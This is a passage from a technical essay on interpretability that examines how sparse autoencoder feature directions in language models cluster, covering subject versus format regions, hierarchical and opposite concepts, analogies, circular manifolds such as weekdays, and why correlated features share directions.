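With thousands of features, chance agreement hardly varies from one shuffle to the next, so the denominator is tiny and even a weak relationship gives a very large ratio.

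A made-up case shows how weak it could be. Suppose both clusterings divide $N=16{,}384$ features into $k=3$ equal groups. If the groupings are unrelated, $2N$ times their mutual information approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(k-1)^2$ degrees of freedom. The standard deviation of the mutual information is therefore

$$\frac{k-1}{\sqrt{2}\,N}\approx 0.000086$$

Adjusted mutual information divides this by about $\ln 3$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.000079. A result 954 standard deviations above chance would then be a score of only 0.075 out of 1. We would get that score if 53% of features were in the matching group, compared with 33% by chance.

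In the same made-up case, the 74 standard deviations would be the more impressive result. The classifier's test set is a fifth of the features, or 3,277. The accuracy of random guessing on that many features has a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, so a gain of 74 standard deviations would raise accuracy from 33% to about 94%. Neither calculation estimates the real values, which depend on the number of groups and their sizes. Li and colleagues plot the raw agreement and accuracy but don't state them in the text.

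Frequency could also explain some of the relationship. In another SAE for the same layer, Li and colleagues sorted the features by frequency and found that those in the last third of the ranking lay more along the main axes of variation in the model's activations. A feature's direction is therefore somewhat related to how often it is active. Phi tends to be low for pairs with very different frequencies, so grouping features by phi may also partly sort them by frequency.

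### The overall shape of the cloud

Li and colleagues also looked at all the feature directions together rather than by group. They computed the covariance matrix of the decoder vectors, whose eigenvalues give the variance along a set of perpendicular axes. If the directions were random, the variance would be similar along every axis. For 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, random matrix theory predicts that the largest eigenvalue would be less than five times the smallest.

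The real eigenvalues instead fall off roughly as a power law. If $\lambda_k$ is the $k$-th largest, then

$$\lambda_k \propto k^{\,s}$$

where Li and colleagues fitted the slope $s$ to the 100 largest eigenvalues. The slope was −0.47 at layer 12, compared with −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. By these slopes, the variance along the first axis is about nine times that along the hundredth at layer 12, but only about three times at layers 0 and 24. Feature directions in the middle of the model are therefore concentrated more heavily in a limited number of dimensions. The fall-off was also steeper for feature directions than for the model's activations.

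A stretched cloud needn't contain any clusters, though. A smooth, cigar-shaped cloud could have exactly the same eigenvalues. To separate the two properties, Li and colleagues estimated the entropy of the cloud from the distance between each feature and its near neighbours, and compared it with the entropy of a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance:

$$\text{clustering entropy}=H_{\text{Gaussian}}-H_{\text{features}}$$

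A Gaussian has the highest possible entropy for a given covariance, so more clustering should make this difference larger. Li and colleagues write that the features are especially clustered in the middle layers, but also that clustering entropy is lower there, which by their definition means less clustering. Because these statements conflict, we can't tell from this result which layers have the most clustering.

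### Biology, chemistry and other named subjects

Biology and chemistry papers are both scientific papers, so three coarse regions are too broad to separate the two subjects. No published study seems to have compared the directions of features for biology, chemistry and a third subject such as law. It is therefore an open question whether biology features lie closer to chemistry features than to law features, although people often use this kind of example to explain feature geometry.

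The closest thing to such a test covers only biology. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) used an introductory biology textbook and a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features. They first looked for features that were common in the textbook, more characteristic of it than of two textbooks on world history and geology, or concentrated in particular chapters. They then checked whether each feature's supposed meaning was visible in the passages that activated it, and dropped features that were too general, such as those for punctuation. Finally, they linked the remaining features by the Jaccard similarity between the sets of sentences that activated them.

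On the resulting map, material from the same chapter fell in the same area, with sections forming smaller areas inside it. This shows that an SAE has features specific enough to distinguish topics within biology. But the links come from co-occurrence, so the map contains no information about the features' directions. Winnicki and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the chapter structure was built in, because they chose which features to keep partly by how concentrated each one was in particular chapters.

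The filtering method could still supply the features for a proper test. A researcher could repeat it with a chemistry textbook and a law textbook, then run the label-shuffling test on all three sets of features. Filtering that favoured chapter-specific features would matter less, because the comparison would be between subjects rather than chapters.

However, the SAE would need features for the concepts in question. Templeton and colleagues found that their SAEs almost always had a feature for chemical elements mentioned often in the training text, but lacked features for those mentioned rarely or never. A comparison between subjects could therefore end up comparing common chemistry with specialised biology. Some features may also contribute little to the reconstruction. Zhang and Wang report an extreme case in which about 2.5% of an SAE's features supplied nearly all of its total activation.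 A test that weights every feature equally would then mostly measure the directions of features that hardly contribute.

There is one negative result, from biology models rather than language models. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. A UMAP map of the decoder vectors showed no structure, and the average cosine similarity between pairs was 0.0007. An average near zero isn't evidence against clusters, but the lack of structure in the map is somewhat better evidence against them, since these maps tend to exaggerate groups. Features in these models could still be organised by use, and the study based its final maps on co-activation instead of decoder vectors. It is unclear whether the result applies to language models, whose training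 data are so different.

### Subject or format

Texts on the same subject often have a similar format. Mathematical texts use many symbols, and scientific papers have abstracts and citations. A region that seems to be about a subject may therefore reflect the kind of text the subject appears in.

The coarse regions in Gemma-2-2B fit the second explanation at least as well as the first. Chat logs and parliamentary proceedings rarely cover the same topics, but both record people talking to one another. Code and mathematics both use symbols heavily. Li and colleagues used labels that identify a document's source, not its subject, so the labels can't show which explanation is right.

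The LessWrong forum post *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* separates the two more carefully, although it compares texts, not feature directions. It used 688 short texts, most of them presenting the same content in three versions with more or fewer special symbols. The author identified "specialist" features, which respond much more to one kind of text than to others. If these features followed subject, different versions of the same content should activate the same specialists. The sets of specialists activated by different versions had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.15 in GPT-2 Small and 0.18 in Gemma 2 9B, and about a third of the pairs had no specialists in common.

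The full list of feature strengths was instead more similar between texts on the same topic. In GPT-2 Small, these texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for texts on different topics. In Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 0.83 and 0.70. (The post gives slightly different numbers elsewhere, but in the same order.) Both findings can be true, because a text activates many general features as well as specialist ones. However, the "topics" included Python, formal writing and non-English text, which are arguably formats, so the second finding is less clearly about subject.

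*Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) clustered mathematics problems by their SAE activations and found that the clusters matched the data set's topic labels only weakly. If we gave every problem the most common topic in its cluster, we would be right about 11% of the time. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.04. Some clusters leaned towards topics such as group theory or integration, but clusters also differed in problem format, solution length and how many symbols they used. Because all these problems are mathematical, we can infer little from this result about whether mathematics as a whole is separate from biology.

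Features that respond to the same style can have similar directions. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) identified features that respond to informal language in more than one language and compared their decoder vectors with those of 1,000 randomly chosen features from the same SAE, repeating the random draw five times. The random features had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.0007 at layer 9 and 0.0014 at layer 20, almost the same as in the single-cell models. The informal features were considerably more similar to one another, especially at layer 20. Because informality is a style rather than a subject, clusters needn't correspond to subjects.

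Features may also be close because they depend on similar amounts of context. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measured how far back in the text a feature's activation depends on earlier tokens. For each token position $t$, they calculated how sensitive the feature's strength $z$ was to small changes in that token's input vector $\mathbf{x}_t$. They then converted these sensitivities into shares and took the entropy:

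$$p(t)=\frac{\|\partial z/\partial \mathbf{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_{t'}\|\partial z/\partial \mathbf{x}_{t'}\|^2},\qquad H=-\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

A feature that depends equally on two tokens has a value of 1 bit, and one that depends equally on 32 tokens has a value of 5 bits. Lin and colleagues averaged $H$ over each feature's 32 strongest activations. They then chose six features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer where Li and colleagues found their three regions, and looked up the features closest to each in direction. Three of the six show the range of results:

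| Starting feature | $H$ (bits) | Close features by direction, with $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Quality or suitability | 1.50 | Approval (1.55), improvement (1.40), "best" or "optimal" (1.53) |
| People named Robert | 0.98 | Smoking and health (1.81), the name "Robert" (1.00), the word "once" (1.50) |
| Conditional statements | 5.09 | Effectiveness of medical procedures (5.30), inclusive language (5.41), disappointment (3.58) |

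The neighbours of the first feature are clearly related to it. Those of the third seem to have no common subject, but two of them depend on a similarly long stretch of text. Lin and colleagues also looked up the features with the most similar labels, and these often had very different values of $H$. The features with labels most similar to that of the conditional feature were all about conditional language or possibility, with values between 1.44 and 3.36.

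Six features are too few to establish a general rule, and poor machine-written labels may partly explain the odd-looking neighbours. Still, the examples help explain why Zhang and Wang found only a moderate correlation between similarity of direction and similarity of meaning. The examples also suggest another control for the biology and chemistry test. Features for biology and chemistry as topics both depend on long passages, so they could be close for that reason alone. A comparison with law would guard against this only if the law features depended on equally long passages.

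## Hierarchies, opposites and circles within a cluster

Features can be related in several ways. A mammal is a kind of animal, hot is the opposite of cold, Vienna is to Austria as Bern is to Switzerland, and Tuesday comes after Monday. Each kind of relation should produce its own arrangement of directions, and in some of them related features aren't close. Averaging cosine similarity over all "related" pairs mixes these arrangements.

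### Feature splitting

Many groups of close features result from feature splitting, in which a larger SAE has several narrow features where a smaller SAE has one broad feature. For example, Bricken and colleagues found three base64 features in place of one. The first is mostly active on digits, the second on letters, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary text.

The SAE's loss explains why this happens. Suppose the activation vector is $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}$ on base64 digits and $\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{t}$ on base64 letters, where $\mathbf{t}$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf{s}$ and 0.3 times as long. A single feature pointing along $\mathbf{s}$ reconstructs the shared part but leaves a squared error of $0.09\,\|\mathbf{s}\|^2$ on every token. Two features pointing along $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}$ and $\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{t}$ remove that error. Only one of them is active on any token, so the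 sparsity penalty hardly changes. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{1-0.09}{1+0.09}\approx 0.83$$

Splitting therefore produces close neighbours whenever the difference between the subtypes is small compared with what they share. If $\mathbf{t}$ were as long as $\mathbf{s}$, the two new features would be perpendicular.

### Broader and narrower concepts

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derive a more specific geometry for families of concepts. They work with the last step of a language model, where it chooses the next token. If $\boldsymbol\lambda(x)$ is the final activation vector for a context $x$, and $\boldsymbol\gamma(y)$ is the vector that the model stores for a token $y$, the probability of that token is

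$$P(y\mid x)\propto \exp\big(\boldsymbol\lambda(x)\cdot\boldsymbol\gamma(y)\big)$$

This formula doesn't fix the angles between token vectors. One could stretch every $\boldsymbol\gamma$ along some axis, shrink every $\boldsymbol\lambda$ to compensate, and get the same predictions with different angles. Park and colleagues therefore use a "causal inner product", chosen so that concepts that can vary independently, such as the gender of a word and the language it is in, come out perpendicular. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains, this is the ordinary dot product after whitening the token vectors:

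$$\mathbf{g}(y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\boldsymbol\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\boldsymbol\gamma(y)-\mathrm{E}[\boldsymbol\gamma]\big)$$

In this space, the vector for "animal" should have the same positive dot product with $\mathbf{g}(y)$ for every animal word and zero for every other word. This condition fixes both the vector's length and its direction.

The hierarchy result follows from what the vectors are supposed to do. Adding a concept's vector to the context should make the model more likely to name that concept, without changing anything unrelated. A step from "bird" to "fish" should change which animal the model names but not how likely it is to name an animal. That step must therefore be perpendicular to the animal vector. By similar reasoning, so must the step from "animal" to "mammal":

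$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}}\perp\big(\mathbf{v}_{\text{mammal}}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}}\big)$$

Here is a small invented case in three dimensions, with values rounded:

- animal: $(2,\ 0,\ 0)$
- mammal: $(2,\ 1.5,\ 0)$
- bird: $(2,\ -0.75,\ 1.3)$
- fish: $(2,\ -0.75,\ -1.3)$

The mammal, bird and fish vectors are each the animal vector plus a refinement of length 1.5 perpendicular to it. Their tips form a triangle. With a fourth kind of animal they would form a tetrahedron, and the general name for such shapes is a simplex. Dividing mammals into dogs, tigers and elephants would add another triangle, at right angles to the first. Park and colleagues call the shapes built up in this way polytopes.

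A parent and child are perpendicular only in the sense that the *difference* between them is perpendicular to the parent. Their own cosine similarity is the length of the parent divided by the length of the child:

$$\cos(\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}},\mathbf{v}_{\text{mammal}})=\frac{\|\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}}\|}{\|\mathbf{v}_{\text{mammal}}\|}=\frac{2}{2.5}=0.8$$

Mammal and bird have a cosine similarity of only 0.46. The theory doesn't determine how long a refinement is. A refinement three times as long as the parent vector would put the parent and child 72 degrees apart. A perfect hierarchy can therefore form a tight cluster or barely cluster at all.

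*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports a mean cosine similarity of about 0.72 between parents and children in WordNet, a database that links English words by relations such as "is a kind of". The child's refinement, meaning its vector minus the parent's, was almost perpendicular to the parent. The refinements of siblings had a cosine similarity of about −0.30, close to the −0.33 between vectors from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners. If these averages held for a single family, each refinement would be about as long as the parent vector, and two siblings would have a cosine similarity of about 0.37. A concept and its ancestor three levels up would have about the same similarity, because it shrinks by a factor of 0.72 at each level.

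A value of 0.37 is far above chance, but a clustering algorithm that links features only above 0.5 would not link mammals and birds directly. They would end up in the same cluster only if the SAE also had a feature for animals in general, because each is close enough to that parent feature to be linked to it.

An SAE can divide the same hierarchy into features in more than one way. It could reconstruct the mammal vector above with an animal feature of strength 2 plus a feature of strength 1.5 pointing along $(0,1,0)$, which would respond to whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals. Or it could use a single mammal feature of strength 2.5 pointing along $(0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)$ and leave the animal feature inactive. Both reconstructions are exact, but the cosine similarity between the animal and mammal features is 0 in the first and 0.8 in the second, even though the model's own geometry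 is identical. The sparsity penalty favours the second because its strengths add up to 2.5 instead of 3.5. However, the animal feature is then inactive on mammals, a fault called feature absorption.

### Whether the right angles come from meaning

Park and colleagues tested their predictions on 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma-2B, an older model than Gemma-2-2B. In slides presenting the same work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) compare the concepts' cosine similarities with their distances in WordNet and with the similarities for shuffled vectors.

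Critics replied that the same geometry appears where there is no hierarchy to represent. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* applied the original code to a list of emotions and to five groups of random words. Among the emotions, "joy" and "sadness" came out perpendicular instead of opposed. The random groups, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", also produced right angles and simplices. A later version of the critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, concludes that the results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces, where random vectors are nearly perpendicular.

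The objection holds for simplices. Any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle, and any four that aren't in a plane form a tetrahedron, so finding these shapes is no evidence about meaning. But high dimension can't explain the hierarchical right angles. If a parent $\mathbf{p}$ and child $\mathbf{c}$ were unrelated random vectors of equal length, they would be nearly perpendicular, but $\mathbf{p}$ would not be perpendicular to $\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{p}$. Because $\mathbf{p}\cdot(\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{p})\approx-\|\mathbf{p}\|^2$, the cosine similarity between $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{p}$ would be about −0.71.

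Park, the original paper's first author, made a similar reply but identified another way to get right angles without meaning. The words used to estimate the child are normally a subset of those used to estimate the parent. To see why this matters, suppose each concept vector is the plain average of its words' vectors, and the word vectors are mutually perpendicular with length one. If the parent has $N$ words and the child has $n$ of these, then

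$$\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{c}=\frac{n}{nN}=\frac{1}{N},\qquad \mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{p}=\frac{N}{N^2}=\frac{1}{N},\qquad \mathbf{p}\cdot(\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{p})=0$$

The right angle is exact whatever the words mean. This probably explains the nonsense result, since the broad category in that test contained the words of the narrow ones. Park and colleagues addressed the problem by splitting the words so that parent and child shared none. In this simple calculation, six meaningless words for the parent and three different ones for the child would give a cosine similarity of −0.58, so a right angle that remained after the split would have to come from the words' meanings.

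Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, avoid the problem by giving each concept only the vector of its own word, so no concept's vector is built from another's. One of their examples has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. They computed the vectors' principal components, the perpendicular axes along which the vectors vary most. All the words had roughly the same value on the first component. The second separated plants from animals, and the next two separated flower from tree and bird from fish. The pattern appeared both in Gemma-2B's token vectors and in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns one vector per word.

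The hierarchy is therefore real, but Nava and Wyart trace it to word statistics and argue that the right angles are only approximate. Neither they nor Park and colleagues studied SAE features.

### Opposite meanings and opposite directions

SAE features with opposite meanings, such as "hot" and "cold", don't generally point in opposite directions. Among Gemma Scope features at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 20 pairs with opposite meanings had an average cosine similarity close to that of randomly chosen pairs.

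Features with nearly opposite directions also did not generally have opposite meanings. The most opposed pair at layer 10 had a cosine similarity of −0.99, but one feature's label was about the word "Great" in phrases and titles, and the other's was about questions and conversions involving measurements. Another pair, at −0.96, had labels about sports injuries and the influence of celestial bodies. Machine-written labels can be wrong, but errors would have to be very common to hide a general rule that opposed directions mean opposite things.

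Steering gave similar results. Adding the sadness direction made the model's answers to "How are you?" sadder in 8 of 20 trials. Subtracting the happiness direction made them sadder in only 2 of 20, and 15 were neutral. The samples are small, but they don't suggest that the model represents sadness as negative happiness.

The geometry of hierarchies suggests why. Hot and cold are both temperatures, so their vectors could share a parent component $\mathbf{p}$ and differ by opposite refinements:

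$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{hot}}=\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{t},\qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{cold}}=\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{t},\qquad \cos=\frac{\|\mathbf{p}\|^2-\|\mathbf{t}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{p}\|^2+\|\mathbf{t}\|^2}$$

If the refinement is about as long as the parent, as the WordNet averages imply, the cosine similarity between two opposites is close to zero. They would then look like a random pair, even though their vectors contain both the shared part and the contrast. Testing this would require an independent estimate of the parent vector $\mathbf{p}$, for example from a general temperature feature. Subtracting the average of the two vectors wouldn't work, because the remainders would be exactly opposite for any pair.

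Some features do come in opposed pairs. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied "dense" features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. For each feature $i$ they looked for the partner $j$ that gave the highest value of

$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\ \cos\big(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j\big)\,\cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j\big)$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ is a feature's encoder vector and $\mathbf{d}$ its decoder vector. If both cosines are near −1, the product is near 1. Most dense features scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. Two near-identical features would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues checked for such duplicates and found none. The pattern held in GPT-2 and Gemma, and for two kinds of SAE.

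The pairs exist because an SAE feature's strength can't be negative, so the SAE needs two features for a line that the model uses in both directions. Sun and colleagues showed that these lines are in the model's activations and aren't a by-product of SAE training. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from the activations at layer 25, and a new SAE trained on what remained had hardly any dense features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features didn't have this effect.

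Few of these lines run between a word and its antonym. Some track the position of a token in its sentence or paragraph, and one correlates strongly with how uncertain the model is about the next token. Others change meaning with the text. A pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues steered the model with this pair, a language model judging the output found 4% of cases unclear when it judged by examples from the same text, and 71% when the examples came from other texts. Such dense pairs may account for some of the strange combinations among the most opposed Gemma Scope features, since a label based on examples from many texts would be almost meaningless.

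### Analogies

In a word analogy such as "Vienna" is to "Austria" as "Bern" is to "Switzerland", the step from the country's vector to the capital's should be the same for both pairs, so the four points should form a parallelogram. If the steps have the same direction but different lengths, the points form a trapezoid.

Li and colleagues looked for these shapes in Gemma-2-2B by computing the difference between every pair of SAE feature directions and grouping the differences with k-means. A group of similar differences would correspond to a relation such as "capital of", but they found mostly noise.

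To find out why, they examined the model's activations in an early layer, using word pairs with known relations. These didn't form good parallelograms either. The activations varied most along an axis that mainly reflected word length, which has nothing to do with capitals. "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words, which pulls its corner out of place.

As an invented example, suppose the step from country to capital is 1 along a "capital" axis, and each letter counts for 0.2 along a "length" axis. Vienna is one letter shorter than Austria, and Bern is seven letters shorter than Switzerland, so the two steps are $(1,\ -0.2)$ and $(1,\ -1.4)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.73, and it rises to 1 if we remove the length axis.

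Li and colleagues removed such "distractor" directions with linear discriminant analysis. This method looks for directions $\mathbf{w}$ along which the differences vary a lot between relations and little within each relation, by making the ratio

$$\frac{\mathbf{w}^{T}\Sigma_{\text{between}}\,\mathbf{w}}{\mathbf{w}^{T}\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\mathbf{w}}$$

as large as possible, where the two $\Sigma$ are covariance matrices. In the resulting subspace, the differences formed tight groups by relation, and the parallelograms and trapezoids were much better. The method uses the relation labels to choose the subspace, however, and with thousands of dimensions and few word pairs it could make almost any labelled groups look tidy. The improvement would be more convincing on word pairs that the method hadn't seen.

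The cleaned-up shapes are also in the model's activations, so they don't show that SAE features form parallelograms. A possible reason the features don't is that an SAE may not need a separate feature for each city. If the activation for Vienna is the sum of an Austria vector and a capital-city vector, the SAE can reconstruct it with those two features. The capital-city relation would then be a feature that Vienna and Bern share, and there would be no four feature directions to form a parallelogram.

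### Circles of weekdays and months

The days of the week form a cycle, which a single direction can't represent. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used clusters of SAE features to look for concepts that need two or more dimensions. They reasoned that an SAE would represent such a concept with many features that have similar directions, so clustering the decoder vectors would group those features together.

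They first cluster the SAE's decoder vectors by cosine similarity. For each cluster, they pass activations through the SAE, set every feature outside the cluster to zero, and reconstruct the activations from the remaining features. They then plot the reconstructions along their principal components and look for shapes.

Researchers divided about 25,000 features from GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 of the clusters. Three showed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, with the items in the right order. The first principal component usually measured how strongly the concept was present, and the circle appeared in the next two or so components, so the whole shape is more like a cone.

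Engels and colleagues also scored the clusters automatically. One score tests whether many points lie in a narrow band, which would suggest that the shape combines separate simpler features. The other tests whether the two coordinates are statistically independent after some rotation, as latitude and longitude might be. A concept that needs two dimensions should show neither property. The weekday, month and year clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two scores.

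For Mistral-7B, they linked each of the SAE's 65,536 features to its two nearest neighbours, removed links below a cosine similarity of 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters. They looked at roughly 2,000 of these and found only two clear circles, one of weekdays and one of months. Both circles also had extra points in sensible places, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

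The model uses these circles. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral-7B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", then moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane they had found by clustering SAE features also worked. At layer 8, its effect was about four fifths as large as that of a plane fitted directly to these prompts. At layer 6, the SAE plane still worked well, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect. The circles therefore aren't an artifact of the clustering, although word statistics may explain why they form.

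Finding only two cases in 2,000 clusters doesn't show that such shapes are rare. Engels and colleagues list several possible reasons for the low number, including shapes with more than two dimensions, clustering too weak to find them, and failures to recognise shapes they saw.

When a cluster's directions form a circle, some of them can also be nearly orthogonal to each other. Suppose each weekday's direction has a shared component and a circular one, both of length 0.71. Directions for consecutive days then have a cosine similarity of 0.81, but the similarity between Monday and Thursday is only 0.05. Linking nearest neighbours will still connect all seven days, so the cluster's average cosine similarity can be misleading.

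### How SAEs cover a curve

A circle of weekdays is a feature manifold, a curved set of points that represents one graded concept. Temperature, colour and historical dates are other candidates. Each SAE feature has only one direction, so an SAE has to approximate the curve with several straight lines.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs of different sizes on points from a single circle. With 4, 8 or 24 features, the SAE spread the directions around the circle and each feature was active on its own arc. We can work out roughly what the SAE gains from this. If $n$ directions are evenly spaced and only the nearest is active, the average squared error for a circle of radius 1 is

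$$\frac12-\frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

| Features on the circle | Cosine similarity of neighbours | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 0.006 |

As the SAE adds features, the error keeps falling and neighbouring features get closer together. With 24 features, the circle would look like a cluster of near-duplicates, though the model represents just one concept. This is a form of feature splitting in which the subtypes aren't separate concepts. Engels and colleagues trained SAEs with ten features on a circle from two random starting points, and the features settled in different places, which is a problem for finding a unique set of features.

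*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. Goodfire calls the arrangement above shattering, because different features represent different points. In compact capture, a few features together represent the whole manifold, like the axes of a graph. In dilution, which falls between the two, a moderate number of features each cover a region and overlap with others.

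All three appeared when Goodfire trained SAEs on synthetic shapes such as spheres and Möbius strips. The SAEs captured the shapes best when they could use about four features per activation, shattered them with fewer, and diluted them with more.

SAEs trained on a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed dilution. For example, one feature responded to cold weather, at one end of the temperature manifold, and a different feature responded to extreme heat, at the other end. Hot and cold were different regions of one curve, which is another reason not to expect them to have opposite directions. Among the features for calendar years, some were active on every year ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. With all five SAE designs tested, reconstructing a manifold took many more features than the manifold had dimensions.

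A manifold looks like a cluster of directions only if many features cover it closely. A few features can also capture it by acting as axes, which may be perpendicular and so form no cluster. Michaud and colleagues found something like this when they let the strength of the concept vary, as it does in the weekday cone. The SAEs then stopped benefiting from extra features at about two per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis. A flat circle would then have four features in two opposed pairs, with no cluster.

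The directions in Gemma Scope suggest that very close coverage is uncommon. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, most features were closer to their nearest neighbour than expected by chance, but few were extremely close. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these neighbours in one SAE and found that none activated on any of more than 250 million tokens, so the pairs were leftovers from training.

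Cosine similarity may miss manifolds that co-activation can find. In a small test on Llama 3.1 8B, with three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature, decoder cosine similarity did not separate the three groups, but measures of co-activation did. Goodfire's search for manifolds therefore groups features by their activity patterns and ignores their directions. Engels and colleagues had suggested a compromise that links features by the higher of their cosine similarity and Jaccard similarity.

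## Why related features end up near each other

When two features are correlated, each is evidence for the other, so a network can reconstruct both more efficiently if their directions overlap. The standard account of superposition instead predicts that training will push related features apart. Prieto and colleagues attribute this error to the assumption that features are statistically independent.

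### When interference helps

Prieto and colleagues use the small ReLU network from Elhage and colleagues' toy models. If $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ (a column of the matrix $W$) and $f_i$ its strength, the reconstruction is

$$\hat f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2 f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)\,f_j+b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is the interference from the other features. Interference from features independent of feature $i$ is unrelated to whether feature $i$ is present, but interference from correlated features tends to be large when feature $i$ is present, so it can supply part of the signal.

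The smallest case has two features that are always active together and a single dimension to store them in. Let each have a weight of $1/\sqrt2$ and ignore the bias. When both have strength 1, the network reconstructs the first as

$$\hat f_1=\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times1=1$$

Half of the signal comes from the feature itself and half from its partner. The squared weights add up to 1, whereas two separate dimensions would need a total of 2. But when one feature appears alone, the network reconstructs it at one half and gives the absent feature a false signal of one half, for a total squared error of $\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac12$.

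Whether sharing a direction reduces error depends on how often the two features appear together rather than alone. Suppose both are present in a fraction $p$ of texts, and each is present alone in a fraction $q$. Sharing then gives an average squared error of $q$. The main alternative is the opposed pair from the older toy models, with weights of 1 and −1. It reconstructs a lone feature exactly, but two features that are present together cancel out, so its average squared error is $2p$. Sharing is therefore better when $q<2p$, or equivalently when the Jaccard similarity is above 0.2.

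This sum also shows that features can align without being correlated. If two independent features are each active with probability $r$, then $p=r^2$ and $q=r(1-r)$, and sharing is better whenever $r$ is above one third. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a similar finding by Tom McGrath. In a version of the network without a bias, two important, independent features could align near $1/\sqrt2$ if they were active often enough. Most SAE features are active much less often, so this is unlikely to explain many clusters.

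A negative bias limits the false signals. Take the words "December" and "Christmas", both with weights of $1/\sqrt2$. Suppose that "Christmas" almost never appears without "December", but that half of the texts with "December" don't mention "Christmas". Adding a bias of −0.25 to the output for "Christmas" gives:

| Words in the text | Correct value for "Christmas" | Without bias | With bias and ReLU |
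|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Only "December" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Only "Christmas" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On texts that mention "December", the average squared error for "Christmas" falls from 0.125 to 0.0625. Most texts contain neither word, and without the ReLU, the bias would produce a value of −0.25 on all of them. The drawback is a weaker signal on the rare text that mentions "Christmas" alone.

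With many features, the best network with $m$ dimensions and no ReLU projects the data onto its top $m$ principal components. If the data vary along only $m$ axes, the reconstruction is perfect, and the interference on feature $i$ is exactly $(1-\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2)\,f_i$, which is proportional to the signal. This network's squared weights add up to $m$, while a network that treats interference as noise needs a squared length of about 1 for every feature it represents. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, therefore favours shared directions. Real text varies along more than $m$ axes, so some harmful interference remains for the ReLU and bias to remove.

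Prieto and colleagues checked this with 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle, like those of the months. The network's arrangement of the features depended on how many dimensions it had. With fewer than six, it arranged them in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction.

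Correlation between features also makes their arrangement more repeatable across training runs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the relative geometry of ten small networks trained from different random starting points, using each network's table of cosine similarities between all pairs of features. With six features in two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' tables was 0.18 when the features were uncorrelated, 0.47 when they were correlated in pairs and 0.92 when they were all correlated. With 90 features in 30 dimensions, the corresponding averages were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. A feature's neighbours are therefore close to arbitrary when features are independent, as the older account implied, but the data largely determine them when correlations are widespread.

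### Ten thousand words in a few hundred dimensions

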